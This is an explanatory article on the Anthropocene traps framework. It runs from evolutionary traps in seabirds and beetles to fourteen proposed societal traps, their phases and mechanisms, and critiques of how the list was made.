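# Technology and artificial intelligence in the Anthropocene traps framework

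## What evolutionary traps are and how the idea reached sustainability science

Many seabirds eat floating plastic because it shares cues with their food, such as size and colour. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a response that once helped an animal survive or breed now harms it because its environment has changed. The Anthropocene traps framework applies the idea to human society as a whole. In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) ask whether industrial societies might be as naive about their own course as the seabird is about plastic, and they name fourteen traps in which this may be happening. AI is relevant because one of these traps is a growing reliance on automated systems that may stop serving human needs.

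### How a useful cue becomes harmful

An animal usually has to make a choice before it can observe the consequences. A bird that settles in a wood in spring does not know how many insects will be there when its chicks hatch. But it can see fresh green leaves, and where these have long been a sign of plentiful insects, natural selection favours birds that use them as a cue for where to settle. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto 2006) notes that such cues are usually linked only indirectly to whatever made the choice a good one. A sudden change in the environment can break that link while the animal goes on following the cue.

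*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) distinguished ecological traps, which are bad choices of habitat, from the wider class of evolutionary traps, which covers any decision about behaviour or life history. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) retells an example that involves mating. Male giant jewel beetles look for something large, red-brown and bumpy. One type of brown beer bottle had bumps around its base, and males mobbed discarded bottles while ignoring the fertile females nearby. The manufacturer later removed the bumps, and without that false cue the males went back to the females, though they had learned nothing.

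Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades (2021), in *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, treat eating as a detection problem. An animal can mistakenly accept something worthless or reject something good, and it has a threshold at which it switches from rejecting an item to accepting it. Hunger can make it less choosy. Plastic adds many worthless items whose cues overlap with those of food, so an animal is more likely to eat plastic if the overlap is large, if it is unselective, or if plastic is abundant. Their review counts at least 1,565 species that have eaten plastic.

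Biologists disagree about which cue matters most in leading seabirds to eat plastic. Savoca and colleagues (2016), in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, showed by experiment that plastic left in the sea gives off dimethyl sulfide, an odour that some seabirds probably use to find feeding areas. Dell'Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in a *Comment* on that paper, accept that plastic gives off the odour but doubt that this explains why birds eat it. They argue that the analysis misclassified several species, and that petrels pick plastic by colour whether or not they respond to the smell. They add that currents carry plastic and plankton to the same places, so birds may swallow plastic just because they hunt there. A bird that mistakes plastic for prey, by sight or smell, is fully in an evolutionary trap, but the term fits less well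 if the bird only takes in plastic along with its prey, because it has then hardly chosen the plastic.

### What counts as a trap

Robertson and Hutto ask researchers to show that animals prefer the harmful option, or at least choose it as readily as the alternative, because harm alone does not make a trap. Researchers must also measure survival or breeding under each option and find that animals do worse with the harmful one than they would have with another available option. Robertson and Blumstein give essentially the same conditions, which they take from Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman and from a 2013 review by Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih.

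Preference is hard to establish. Counting animals is not enough, because dominant birds may hold the good habitat and push the rest into the bad one. Watching which sites migrating birds fill first or running a choice experiment gives better evidence. In 2006 Robertson and Hutto found only a few solid cases. In 2019 Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and kept 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species of known conservation status. Those papers covered 100 species, of which 53% were threatened, compared with 12% of birds and 41% of amphibians in general. Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that biologists may study rare animals more closely, so the figure does not show that traps caused the declines.

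Traps also differ in severity, depending on which option animals prefer. In a severe trap, animals prefer the worse option. In an equal-preference trap, they cannot tell the options apart and take each about equally often. An example with invented numbers, loosely based on the set-up in Robertson and Hutto, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose 100 pairs of a bird species choose between two habitats, X and Y, and each pair breeds once and then dies. The birds go wherever the shrubs are denser, and split evenly if the density is equal. Either habitat has room for all of them. On average, a pair in Y leaves 2.4 young that survive to breed, and a pair in X leaves 1.2. Pairs must average 2 for the population to hold steady. Now someone plants shrubs in X, which makes it look better to the birds but no better for raising chicks.

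| Situation | Shrub score, X | Shrub score, Y | Pairs in X | Pairs in Y | Surviving young | Change in population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 4 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 240 | +20% |
| Some planting: equal-preference trap | 8 | 8 | 50 | 50 | 180 | −10% |
| Heavy planting: severe trap | 12 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 120 | −40% |

The whole loss comes from the cue, because habitat Y remains as good as it was at the start, even in the severe trap, where it is empty. If a share *s* of the pairs settles in X, the average pair leaves 2.4 − 1.2*s* young, which falls below 2 once *s* is more than one third. So a population can shrink even when most of its members still choose the better habitat.

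A trap can also form when the cue stays the same but the habitat gets worse. Suppose foresters spray insecticide over half of Y, which cuts breeding there to 1.2 young per pair but doesn't affect the shrubs. The birds will settle in the sprayed and unsprayed halves alike and, with X in its original state, will again produce 180 young in total. The cue and the habitat can also change together. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, for example, the birds will prefer the sprayed half.

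More detailed models give similar results. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) found that traps do most damage when they make up much of the available habitat, greatly reduce survival or breeding, and are very attractive. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson, 2012) reports that damaging existing habitat is more likely to cause extinction than adding new trap habitat, though rapid evolution may save many populations.

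It is not clear which kind of trap plastic is. In laboratory studies, animals often take it as readily as food or less readily, but in a few they prefer it to food. Animals might escape the trap through natural selection or learning, or people might remove the plastic. Santos and colleagues are not hopeful about learning, because the harm tends to be slow and chronic and so gives the animal little feedback connecting it with eating plastic.

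### From animals to societies

Biologists have used the trap concept almost entirely for non-human species. For humans, they usually use the term evolutionary mismatch, such as the mismatch between an appetite for sugar and a diet full of it. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that this difference in terms slowed contact between evolutionary biology and sustainability science, where researchers already used trap concepts widely.

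The idea changes when it is applied to people, who inherit practices as well as genes. *Evolution and sustainability* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Weinberger and Waring, 2024) defines evolution broadly enough to include this, as the appearance of new variants and their unequal transmission, whether the variants are genes, customs or machines. A farming method can therefore spread because it works and become harmful a few decades later, without any genetic change. Unlike the beetle, which did not make the bottle, industrial societies also made most of the conditions they now have to adapt to.

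Humans also have foresight. Unlike a beetle attracted to a beer bottle, a government can investigate whether its energy supply is doing harm. Foresight often fails to keep people out of traps, partly because societies have several levels, and what benefits one level may damage the level above it. A country can gain by burning coal while all countries together lose, and knowing this does little to change that country's incentives.

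The biggest change is in how harm is measured. For animals, the measure is biological fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, while the framework uses human well-being. This includes objective conditions, such as access to sanitation and healthcare, and people's own reports of how content they are or how far they can fulfil their goals. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues define an Anthropocene trap as a phenomenon at work across at least several continents that makes one or more human practices maladaptive, as shown by lower well-being. The loss can range from gradual to catastrophic.

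The meaning of severity changed in this move. Robertson and Hutto defined it by what the animal prefers, and insisted that a trap is a matter of individual behaviour, not of populations. The 2024 paper instead describes severe traps as those with absolute negative effects on the population. The equal-preference trap in the example above also shrank the population, though it is not severe under Robertson and Hutto's definition. For human traps, the paper sets the distinction aside and considers which parts of well-being suffer. Food supply problems, for instance, may begin as worry about getting enough to eat and progress to undernourishment, stunted growth and child deaths.

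A biologist could fairly object that well-being is not fitness, so the evolutionary vocabulary has become an analogy. Natural selection acts on differences in survival and reproduction, which may not match differences in how well people live. An illness of old age brought on by overeating may greatly reduce a person's well-being without affecting how many descendants they have. Parents who have one child instead of four lower their fitness but may still be happy. If "maladaptive" just means "bad for well-being", the theory of natural selection gives no reason to expect that maladaptive practices will tend to die out, or even to call them evolutionary.

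Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues reply that their choice is pragmatic. Scholars still dispute what fitness means for traits that people pass on through culture and deliberately change, and they do not try to settle that dispute. Using well-being lets them study several evolutionary processes together and account for people's ability to pursue goals. This is a good reason to study well-being, but it does not really answer the objection. On balance, the framework seems safest to read as a structured analogy. It keeps the biological sequence of a useful response, a changed environment and then harm, but it lacks the biological test. In the example, anyone could compare breeding in X with breeding in Y, but there is only one global society, and nobody can measure how people would have fared on a different course. Claims about global traps therefore have to rest on trends and expert judgement,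 and they deserve less confidence than the account of the beetle and the bottle.

### Anthropocene, polycrisis, lock-in and the older traps

The rest of the framework's vocabulary comes from sustainability science. The Anthropocene is the present period, in which human activity is a main force shaping the Earth system, meaning the climate, the oceans and the living world together. Some scientists regard it as a new geological epoch, but the framework does not depend on that view.

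A polycrisis is a set of global crises that interact and together do more harm than each would alone. For example, highly specialised farming is vulnerable to shocks, and a warming climate causes more of them, so the two together can increase hunger more than either problem would by itself.

Lock-in means that a course of action has become hard to leave because of what people have already built or agreed around it. For example, owners of power stations and pipelines can recover the money they invested only by using them, which delays the move away from fossil fuels even where alternatives are cheap.

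Researchers who study societies and ecosystems together were describing other kinds of traps long before this framework. In a poverty trap, people are too poor to make the investments that would lift them out of poverty. In a rigidity trap, institutions have become too inflexible to respond when conditions change. Modellers usually represent such a trap as an undesirable stable equilibrium, a state the system returns to after a small disturbance.

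Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues think that many Anthropocene traps are better pictured as systems that keep moving but return to the same path whenever something pushes them aside. Their example is antibiotic resistance. Doctors adopt a new drug, bacteria evolve resistance to it, and the search for the next drug begins. Resistance never settles at a fixed level, and no country can easily leave this cycle, because its patients would be left with medicines that work less and less well. Standard equilibrium models do not describe such a path, and the researchers expect that some of these traps may need entirely new modelling techniques.

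## How the fourteen traps were identified and how a trap closes

To find global traps, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues collected researchers' judgements at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a sustainability research institute at Stockholm University, between 2020 and 2022. They then compared these judgements with data and published work.

### From a staff questionnaire to a list of traps

The team first gave the centre's staff an open-ended questionnaire asking which processes were driving the Anthropocene and why these mattered. Twenty-eight people answered, naming 61 processes in total. The team concluded from the answers that it would have to cover technology, the economy and social life as well as ecosystems.

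Participants knew very different amounts about evolution, so the team held four seminars with twelve speakers. Some speakers had co-written the study, and others were outsiders, including the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson and the economist Jeroen van den Bergh.

Ten participants in this process, who all co-wrote the study, then wrote down candidate traps. Eight of them met for half a day to merge similar suggestions, make them about equally general and consider what they had missed. Fourteen people came to a second half-day workshop, including some who had suggested no traps and were there to criticise. This group agreed on the criteria for a trap, the final list and a general model of how traps develop.

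To count as a trap, a process had to meet three criteria:

1. It began as a useful adaptation.
2. It shows signs of harming human well-being at the global level, or researchers have hypothesised that it will do so in future.
3. It has a trapping mechanism, which makes the harm harder to escape once the mechanism is active.

Fossil fuels meet all three criteria because they gave people cheap energy, they now damage health and the climate, and lock-in makes them hard to give up. A huge volcanic eruption might harm people on every continent, but it would fail the first criterion because it would not have begun as a solution to a problem.

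Three authors (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and Avila Ortega) then assessed each trap using data, published research and their expert opinion, with input from the other ten. Many traps are too general to measure, so the three picked a narrower indicator for each. For contagion, which covers any shock that spreads through a connected world, they looked at pandemics. The phase in the table below therefore describes the indicator better than the whole trap. Phase 1 is initiation, 2 is scaling, 3 is masking and 4 is trapping.

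| Group | Trap | What goes wrong | Indicator | Trapping mechanism | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Simplification | Specialised systems become vulnerable to shocks | Production ecosystems, such as farmland | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Global | Growth-for-growth | Institutions pursue growth at the cost of well-being | Growth without gains in well-being | Constraints, conflict | 4 | Growing |
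| Global | Overshoot | Material growth pushes the Earth system past tipping points | Climate change | Tipping point | 4 | Growing |
| Global | Division | Global cooperation is unstable and may give way to conflict | International conflicts | Conflict | 3–4 | Mixed |
| Global | Contagion | Diseases and other shocks spread through global connections | Pandemics | Constraints | 4 | Growing |
| Technology | Infrastructure lock-in | Complex infrastructure becomes harmful but is costly to abandon | Fossil fuel infrastructure | Constraints | 3–4 | Mixed |
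| Technology | Chemical pollution | Persistent compounds harm people and ecosystems | Lack of safety assessment | Permanence, tipping point | 4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear weapons | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| Technology | Technological autonomy | Automated systems stop serving human needs | AI and robotics | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
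| Technology | Dis- and misinformation | Digital media amplify falsehoods, which can destabilise democracies | Post-truth politics | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
| Structural | Short-termism | Short-term benefits win over long-term ones | Focus on short-term growth | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
| Structural | Overconsumption | Consumers live far from the damage that production does | Ecological and material footprints | Scale mismatch | 4 | Growing |
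| Structural | Biosphere disconnect | People in cities lose sight of what ecosystems do for them | Ignorance of the biosphere | Scale mismatch | 3–4 | Growing |
| Structural | Loss of local social capital | Digital life weakens local ties and creates echo chambers | Polarisation on social media | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

The researchers grouped the traps by the theories they used to explain them. For the global traps they used multi-level selection, the idea that groups compete with each other, as individuals do. Groups that cooperate well tend to outgrow or absorb their rivals, and over thousands of years this has favoured larger societies. The researchers draw the process as a loop. A larger society lets people specialise, which makes production more efficient. As production grows, it needs more resources, which societies get by fighting or cooperating. Cooperation connects societies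 more closely, and the loop begins again at a larger scale.

Each step in the loop has its own trap. Specialisation can remove the variety a system needs to cope with shocks, and the pursuit of efficiency can turn growth into an end in itself. Growing resource needs can exceed what the Earth system can supply. Fighting over resources divides societies, while cooperation connects them more closely, which allows diseases and other shocks to spread between them.

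Technology traps come from the habit of answering the side effects of technology with more technology. Structural traps are by-products of fast change and long supply chains. When conditions change quickly, people forget what was normal a generation ago, and when goods come from far away, buyers do not see what producing them did to the land. The researchers concede that these structural processes are familiar to scholars from sustainability science, but much less familiar as forms of evolution.

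### Four phases, with antibiotics as the example

The researchers' general model has four phases, which they illustrate with antibiotic resistance. In the first phase, initiation, people find a solution to a real problem, in this case by discovering antibiotics and beginning to use them. Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps*, an online guide to the framework, adds rough dates to the example, starting with Fleming's discovery of penicillin in 1928.

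During the second phase, scaling, the solution spreads around the world and people come to depend on it. Hospitals and farms came to rely on antibiotics, and as bacteria evolved resistance to one class of drugs, companies and doctors moved on to the next. Fishing fleets similarly exhausted one stock and sailed on to another. Each move solves the local problem that people can see at the time. Slow, distant or unmonitored harm gets much less attention, and it can build up while each decision looks sensible. Globaia places this phase between the 1950s and the 1990s.

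Masking, the third phase, begins when signs of global harm exist but do not lead to action. According to Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues, people took antibiotics for granted, resistance spread between countries, and poor monitoring delayed the response. Much of the masking occurs because people live far from the harm they cause. A resistant strain that emerges on a farm may kill patients in a hospital on another continent without the farmer ever hearing of it. For most of history, people who damaged their surroundings had to live in them, which gave them a strong reason to change, but global trade and city life have weakened that incentive.

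In the fourth phase, a trapping mechanism takes hold, changing course becomes very hard, and harm to well-being becomes more likely. The researchers point to two mechanisms for antibiotics. Health systems can now hardly do without the drugs, and the emergence of bacteria that resist every available drug might be a tipping point. The researchers cite an estimate of more than a million extra deaths from antibiotic resistance.

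Antibiotic resistance still works as an illustration, though oddly it is not one of the fourteen traps. The researchers mention its death toll when they discuss chemical pollution and also list it among the effects of contagion. This suggests that the borders between the traps are loose, and another group might have divided the same problems into ten traps or twenty.

### Five trapping mechanisms

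To be listed, a process needed a trapping mechanism, and the researchers found five kinds. They took the idea of constraints from evolutionary biology. A population cannot adapt if all its members are alike, because selection needs differences to act on. It may also fail to adapt if a harmful trait is tied to a useful one. In either case, a clear warning is not enough to make it adapt. The Beijer Institute's *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024), a news article from the home institute of two of the authors, gives the example of farming. Reliance on a few very productive crops, such as wheat, rice, maize and soya, greatly increased the supply of calories over the past century but also left the food system vulnerable to extreme weather and new diseases. When a disease attacks one of these crops, farmers who grow nothing else have little else to rely on.

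Conflict is a trapping mechanism when each actor is doing about as well as it can alone, but all could do better if they moved together. No one wants to move first, and they cannot agree on terms. The researchers expect cooperation to be especially hard at the global level, because competition with outsiders helped smaller groups cooperate and humanity as a whole has no outsiders. Powerful actors with a stake in the present course can also block a change that would benefit most people.

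A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system shifts to a different state, and the shift is often hard to reverse. In many such systems, conditions must return to well before the tipping point for the system to recover, which scientists call hysteresis. A lake that turned murky when pollution reached a certain level, for example, may not clear until pollution falls far below that level. Delays make tipping points more dangerous because a society can commit itself to crossing a threshold years before reaching it. Greenhouse gases, for instance, keep warming the planet after people emit them.

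The researchers use "permanence" to mean the tendency of technologies to persist once invented. People pass on what they know, and cheap digital storage makes that knowledge even harder to lose. Nuclear weapons are the main example. The researchers do not think getting rid of them is impossible in theory, but so far it has proved very hard. Permanence appears in four of the five technology traps, including technological autonomy.

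Scale mismatch means that the information people act on no longer fits the time or place of the consequences. A shopper sees the price of beef but not the forest a rancher cleared to produce it, and elections take place long before the full effects of a climate policy appear. The researchers admit that this mechanism is softer than the others, since nothing material prevents better information, but they think it can be just as consequential in practice.

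### Why a single push may not be enough

Whether a trap is a fixed state or a course that keeps drawing society back also affects what kind of remedy could work.

Models of poverty traps usually have two stable states, one in which people are poor and one in which they live well. *Navigating simplicity and complexity of social-ecological systems* (2024) explains that poverty relief in these models aims to move people from the first state to the second. One large push, such as a grant that lets a family buy livestock, may be enough, because the better state is also stable and the family can stay there without further help.

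A push is less effective against a course that corrects itself. A new antibiotic, for example, works only until bacteria evolve resistance. A lasting remedy would have to change what keeps the course going, such as how freely doctors and farmers use antibiotics. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues accept that the older picture still applies to traps in which nothing adapts.

It can be hard to tell whether a system is in a trap. *Navigating simplicity and complexity of social-ecological systems* describes a computer simulation of farming households, built to study how new farming methods affect food security and escape from poverty. The simulation produced behaviour that looked like a trap, but it was difficult to say definitely whether one was forming. It is even harder to tell with the real global economy.

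### A worked example of masking and trapping

An invented example, not part of the study, shows how masking and trapping work together. Suppose a society adopts a technology that brings a benefit of 1 every year. It also does harm, which starts at zero and grows by 0.05 a year, but people can see only a fifth of that harm. Abandoning the technology would cause no disruption at first, but the disruption grows by 0.1 a year as people build their lives around it.

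| Year | Yearly benefit | True yearly harm | Visible yearly harm | One-off cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

The true harm equals the benefit in year 20, and after that the technology does more harm than good. The visible harm doesn't equal the benefit until year 100. By then the true harm is five times the benefit, and leaving costs five times as much as it would have in year 20.

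Anyone who knew the true figures would still leave in year 100. The society is losing 4 a year and would lose 10 once by leaving, so it would make up that loss in about two and a half years. So far the example shows a delay that causes large losses, and it needs one more assumption to become a trap.

Suppose the government will leave only if it expects the harm avoided over the next ten years to make up for what it loses by leaving. It would leave in year 19 if it saw all the harm, but it never leaves if it sees only a fifth. In that case, leaving in year *t* would avoid visible harm of 0.1*t* + 0.5 over the next ten years, but the government would give up a benefit of 10 and lose another 0.1*t* by leaving. The two terms in *t* cancel, so leaving always looks like a net loss of 9.5, however great the actual harm.

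The government never leaves because the cost of leaving rises and because it sees only a fifth of the harm. If the cost stayed at 2, the same government would leave in year 115. If the cost still rose but the government saw two fifths of the harm, it would leave in year 90. Looking twenty years ahead would help less, since a government that did so but still saw only a fifth of the harm would leave in year 180. The exact cancellation depends on the numbers chosen, but with any horizon shorter than ten years, the visible case for leaving gets weaker every year.

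Change in the example is much smoother than in the real world. The harm from a real technology rarely grows in a straight line, and a tipping point would make the cost of leaving jump suddenly. Nothing in the example adapts, either, as bacteria do. Still, it may help explain why the researchers treat masking as a separate phase. By the time the harm is plain to everyone, leaving may have become too expensive for a government focused on the next few elections.

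### How far advanced the traps are

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that twelve of the fourteen traps could be in the trapping phase. They place eight firmly in that phase, while the other four (division, infrastructure lock-in, misinformation and biosphere disconnect) may only have reached masking. Technological autonomy and the loss of local social capital have not passed masking and may still be scaling. The researchers also report an average phase of 3.67, but this figure means little because the phases are ranks, and nobody knows whether the step from scaling to masking is as large as the step from masking to trapping.

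The Beijer Institute's article publicizing the study describes twelve traps as "in an advanced state" and humankind as on the verge of getting stuck. It doesn't mention that four of the twelve were doubtful.

Ten traps are growing and four show mixed trends. "Growing" means that the phenomenon is getting larger, not necessarily more harmful. For biosphere disconnect, part of the evidence is that more than half of the world's people now live in cities. That may well weaken their awareness of distant ecosystems, but moving to a city also brings many people better work and healthcare, so the trend alone is not enough to tell whether they are worse off.

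Some of the trends are also uncertain or mixed. New infectious diseases seem to be appearing more often, but the researchers note that better monitoring may explain part of the rise. The number of nuclear-armed states rose slightly in this century and some countries abandoned disarmament treaties, but the total number of warheads fell. Many older kinds of chemical pollution have declined while new ones have increased. Renewable energy has become much cheaper, yet investment in fossil fuel infrastructure continues.

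The same three authors also judged how the traps affect one another, and found that they mostly make each other worse.

### How much the method can support

One circle of people did nearly everything, which is the obvious weakness of this process. The questionnaire went to the staff of one institute. Ten authors proposed the traps, three authors assessed them, and when the three disagreed about how traps interact, other authors helped settle it. Every author had a post at an institution in Stockholm. The critics at the second workshop were some check on this, and at least one of the fourteen people there was not an author, since the study has only thirteen. But nobody can tell from this process whether a different panel would have produced a similar list. Central bankers or farmers in Kenya would probably have left out some of these traps and added others.

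The panel's location may matter as well as its size. In *Decolonising polycrisis*, Ruwanpura, Cederlöf and Ramasar (2025) argue that scholars have studied the polycrisis mainly as it affects the global North, although overlapping crises have long been normal in the South. They criticise the field in general, but a study by thirteen researchers based in Stockholm does little to address this criticism.

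The method is also partly circular. The same workshop settled both the final list of traps and the criteria, so the criteria were not an independent test of the candidates. The researchers then built the four-phase model from the fourteen traps and used it to judge how far each one had progressed. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but it means the good fit between the model and the traps is not evidence for the model.

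For the same reason, twelve out of fourteen is not a rate. The researchers were looking for processes that trap people, so they would be expected to find mostly harmful ones. Measuring how often successful innovations end in traps would require including innovations that did not. CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are a good candidate. They were useful and spread around the world, and for decades nobody noticed that they were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut their production, and later they phased them out almost completely. People got out even though CFCs had gone through three phases and most of a fourth.

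The second criterion admits harms that researchers have only hypothesised. This makes it looser than the study's own definition of a trap, under which lower well-being reveals that a practice has become maladaptive. The looser rule makes sense because anyone who waited for proof of harm would recognise a trap only after it had closed, which would be too late in the case of nuclear war. But the criterion does not specify how credible a prediction of harm must be, and someone has predicted disaster from almost every major technology.

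Two lists would have been better, one of processes that already do measurable harm worldwide and one of processes that may do so. Fossil fuel infrastructure would go on the first, since it already contributes heavily to deaths from air pollution. Technological autonomy would go on the second, because the researchers describe many of AI's effects as largely unknown. A single table makes the evidence for the weaker cases look stronger than it is.

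Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues claim little more than this criticism allows. They call their assessment a first step by a group of experts, not a conclusive result, and invite others to scrutinise it. As a first step, the list is a reasonable set of hypotheses from people who know a great deal about ecosystems and somewhat less about weapons or AI. The placement of a single trap in phase 3 or phase 4 deserves little weight, but the account of how useful things become hard to give up deserves more because readers can test it against cases they know well.

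### Who is trapped, and by whom

Another objection would remain even if the panel had been perfect. In the Beijer Institute's article, Søgaard Jørgensen describes the human species as in some ways "too smart for its own future good". Critics of the Anthropocene idea object to this way of talking. Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, argue that particular people, not humankind in general, created the fossil fuel economy and keep it going, while many others had no say. They argue that tracing climate change to an evolved human skill with fire is bad analysis and also discourages action, since nobody can hold a species to account.

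Kelecha (2026), in *Polycrisis and global inequality*, makes a similar criticism of research on the polycrisis. Kelecha argues that much of this work treats crises as shared by everyone, when the worst effects fall on poorer regions and on people who already had the least. It also presents these crises as new, although much of the global South has lived with them for a long time.

The worked example above has this fault because it has a single society that gets all the benefit and suffers all the harm. Suppose instead that one country gets all the benefit while nine tenths of the harm falls on others. Even if that country saw all the harm, its own share would not outweigh its benefit until year 200. For 180 years it would be rational, if selfish, for it to continue something that does more harm than good overall. An observer who looked only at the total might think that humanity was stuck,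 when one country was doing well and the rest could not stop it.

Albert (2025), in *Capitalism, complexity, and polycrisis*, agrees with Marxist critics that most polycrisis research neglects the firms and investors who cause crises and profit from them. Albert thinks the difficulties with AI, for example, come from the profit-seeking companies that control it as well as from the technology itself. But Albert also thinks that rivalry between states has causes other than capitalism, and that Marxists have paid little attention to how a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another. That seems right, and it means a framework like this one is still useful, provided that its users also ask who benefits.

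The traps study goes some way towards this. It refers to modern industrialised societies as well as to humanity, and it lists powerful actors with entrenched interests among the things that keep a harmful course going. In their introduction to the journal issue that contains the study, Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether human success will include everyone or only a few. *More than a buzzword?* (Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues, 2025), which Søgaard Jørgensen co-wrote, calls on polycrisis researchers to trace power and to draw on more kinds of knowledge.

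*Putting power in perspective* (Lambert-Peck, Echaubard and colleagues, 2024), a review of how studies of smaller, social-ecological traps deal with power, also describes a growing recognition that researchers need to examine politics and the unequal sharing of risks and benefits. The list of fourteen traps gives an indicator, a mechanism, a phase and a trend for each, but does not identify who benefits and who is harmed. To do so, an entry for fossil fuels would need to distinguish the owners of a coal mine from the people who live downwind of the power station.

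## How technical fixes create the next problem

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues trace all five technology traps to what they call the innovation loop, which consists of two self-reinforcing cycles. In the first, a new technology has unintended side effects, and people respond with another technology, which has side effects of its own. In the second, inventors combine existing technologies into more complex ones, which then become parts for later inventions. This second cycle keeps adding to the tools people can use on the problems the first creates.

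### A thousand years of draining Dutch farmland

In the researchers' farming example, farmers took up fertilisers, pesticides and machinery one after another to save on labour. In *Land and Water, Land to Water, Water to Land*, the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw (2023) traces the first cycle in more detail through an older case, the history of Rijnland, a low-lying area around the Dutch city of Leiden.

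People settled in a peat marsh near a mouth of the Rhine and drained it to grow crops. Dry peat decays or blows away, so the land sank, which made it harder to drain and more likely to flood. Farmers dug longer ditches, and by about 900 they were enclosing small areas with dikes. Around 1150, sand closed the river mouth and floods became more frequent. By 1280 the inhabitants had to work together on a larger scale, damming the river upstream and digging canals to carry water away. The canals could also let water in, so they had to add sluices.

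Farmers then cultivated the drained peat intensively, and its surface sank by about a metre a century. Eventually it lay below the water in the drainage channels. From 1408, mills powered by horses or wind lifted water out of the ditches. This kept the fields usable but also kept the peat dry, so the land went on sinking.

The next problem was partly economic. Grain grew poorly on the wet land, so farmers turned to grazing. This needed fewer workers, and many people moved to the towns. Industries there needed fuel and little forest was left, so farmers dug up their peat and sold it. The digging left lakes that eroded the remaining land, and it reduced income from the land tax, which paid for the dams.

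In the 17th century, rich townspeople paid for rows of windmills to pump some of the lakes dry. The huge Haarlemmermeer was drained only after steam pumps became available and two storms in 1836 drove its water to the gates of Amsterdam and into the streets of Leiden. It was dry by 1852. Large parts of the western Netherlands now lie between one and six metres below sea level.

The innovation loop describes the pumps well but misses other parts of this history. The closing of the river mouth was a natural event, and grain prices largely determined when draining a lake was profitable. One of the most important responses was an institution, a water authority that could overrule every other authority in the area on water. Rijnland is also a doubtful example of a trap by the framework's own measure, since people in the Netherlands live very well. Still, leaving did become harder. In the 18th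 century the inhabitants wondered whether the area was still worth the expense, but abandoning it would have caused major floods.

Van der Leeuw holds that new technologies "always have unintended and unexpected consequences". That is probably true, but the consequences may be small. When governments phased out CFCs, manufacturers turned largely to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. The replacement had created a new problem, but the world was still better off than if it had kept CFCs. A cycle of fixes and new problems becomes a trap only if the side effects grow or become harder to deal with.

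### How technologies build on each other

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call the second cycle a ratchet effect. Technologies rarely disappear once invented, so inventors have more and more of them to build on.

The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, illustrates this with the triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes. Lee de Forest built it in the early 1900s to amplify radio signals, but it failed on its own. In 1911 and 1912, several engineers, including de Forest, made a working amplifier by combining it with other circuit parts. A slightly different combination produced pure radio waves, which led to broadcasting. The triode could also act as a switch, and engineers wired these switches together into logic circuits and, eventually, early computers.

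The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Ten technologies can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Most combinations are useless, so it matters how inventors find the few that work. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, Arthur describes a computer experiment he ran with Wolfgang Polak on this question. They started with one simple logic circuit and let the computer wire copies of it together at random. They gave the computer a list of useful functions, and any circuit that performed one became a part for further combinations.

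After about a quarter of a million steps, the computer had built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Random wiring alone would have had almost no chance of finding it, because the circuit has to give the correct sum, up to nine binary digits long, for each of 65,536 possible pairs of numbers. When the researchers removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits no longer appeared.

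This suggests how the two cycles might work together. In the experiment, complex technology developed only when there were simpler needs to meet along the way, and in the real world the side effects of earlier technology create many such needs. But the experiment covers only the second cycle, because Arthur and Polak fixed the list of needs in advance and no circuit caused a problem. In a review of Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology*, Aronson (2010) connects the two cycles by noting that technologies may solve problems and still create new challenges.

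### From the loop to the five traps

Each global trap arises from one step in the loop that produces it, but the technology traps arise from the innovation loop as a whole. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues consider infrastructure lock-in and chemical pollution basic outcomes of this loop. Existential technology, technological autonomy and misinformation come later because they require advanced technology.

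Computers contributed greatly to all three of the later traps. Creutzig, Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Digitalization and the Anthropocene* that nobody could have designed the hydrogen bomb without electronic computing. AI and social media also run on descendants of those early computers, which used vacuum tubes. A device meant to improve radio reception therefore led indirectly to both the hydrogen bomb and chatbots.

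The innovation loop and the global loop also reinforce each other. Larger and more cooperative societies can often invent more, and their growing need for resources is one of the problems inventors try to solve. New technology strengthens the global loop by allowing more specialisation.

This explanation's weakness is that it would fit almost any harm caused by technology. The loop gives a reason to expect side effects, but not these five traps in particular. Vaccines and bicycles came out of the same loop, which gives no way to distinguish them in advance from leaded petrol.

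### Why the quick fix wins

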